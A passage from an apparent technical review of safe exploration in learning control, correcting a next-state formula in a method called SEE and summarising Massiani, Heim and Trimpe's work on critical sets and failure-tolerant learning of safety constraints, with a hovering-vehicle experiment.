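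The printed formula for the initial model also needs a correction, because it drops every next state outside the permitted range. On the double integrator, where the position limit is 20, action 0 takes the state (19, 2) to (21, 2). The formula leaves only (19, 2), (20, 1), (20, 2) and (20, 3) as possible next states. These are all permitted, so the model omits the true outcome and makes a violation look impossible. The program presumably handled this separately, but any implementation of SEE needs to keep "outside the range" as a possible outcome.

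### Learning only the failures that matter

SEE searches for the largest zone it can find, regardless of what the learner will later do there. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) argue that this is often unnecessary. They start from a nominal policy, the one the designer wants to use, and change its action only when safety requires it. The learner keeps a set K of allowed state-action pairs and takes the allowed action closest to the nominal one.

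K has to be accurate only for certain actions. Suppose that in some state, the actions from −1 to 1 let the system avoid failure forever, and all others eventually lead to failure. If the nominal action is 1.4, the closest safe action is 1, which is 0.4 away. K must exclude the unsafe actions that are at least as close to 1.4, which are those above 1 and up to 1.8. It may wrongly include 3, because the learner would never choose it while 1 is available. If the nominal action is 0.5, K doesn't have to exclude anything in that state.

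Massiani and colleagues use the term "critical set" for the pairs that K must exclude. They prove that if K is closed and contains the best safe actions, the learner acts as if it knew every safe pair if and only if K excludes the critical set. They propose learning K by following the nominal policy as closely as K allows and updating K from the results.

They tested this on a simulated hovering vehicle with one state variable and one action. The vehicle failed four times in 20 episodes, which gave 196 samples. By then, the learned policy differed from the best safe one by an average of 2% of the action range, although K missed 43% of the safe state-action pairs. When the nominal policy chose actions at random, every unsafe action mattered, and the learner recovered 91% of the safe set.

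The four failures rule out this way of learning for a machine that must never fail. It suits a simulator, or a cheap robot that can fall over without damage, especially if the nominal policy is fixed. SEE's aim makes more sense when failures are unacceptable and the designer doesn't yet know what the system will have to do. Changing the nominal policy changes the critical set, and a learner that has learned only the old set may have to fail again. Massiani and colleagues leave open how many more samples a changing policy would require.

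Learning only what the task needs does not itself require failures. SageMPC and SageDynX use certificates to choose what to try, and they stop exploring once further knowledge could not improve the result much.
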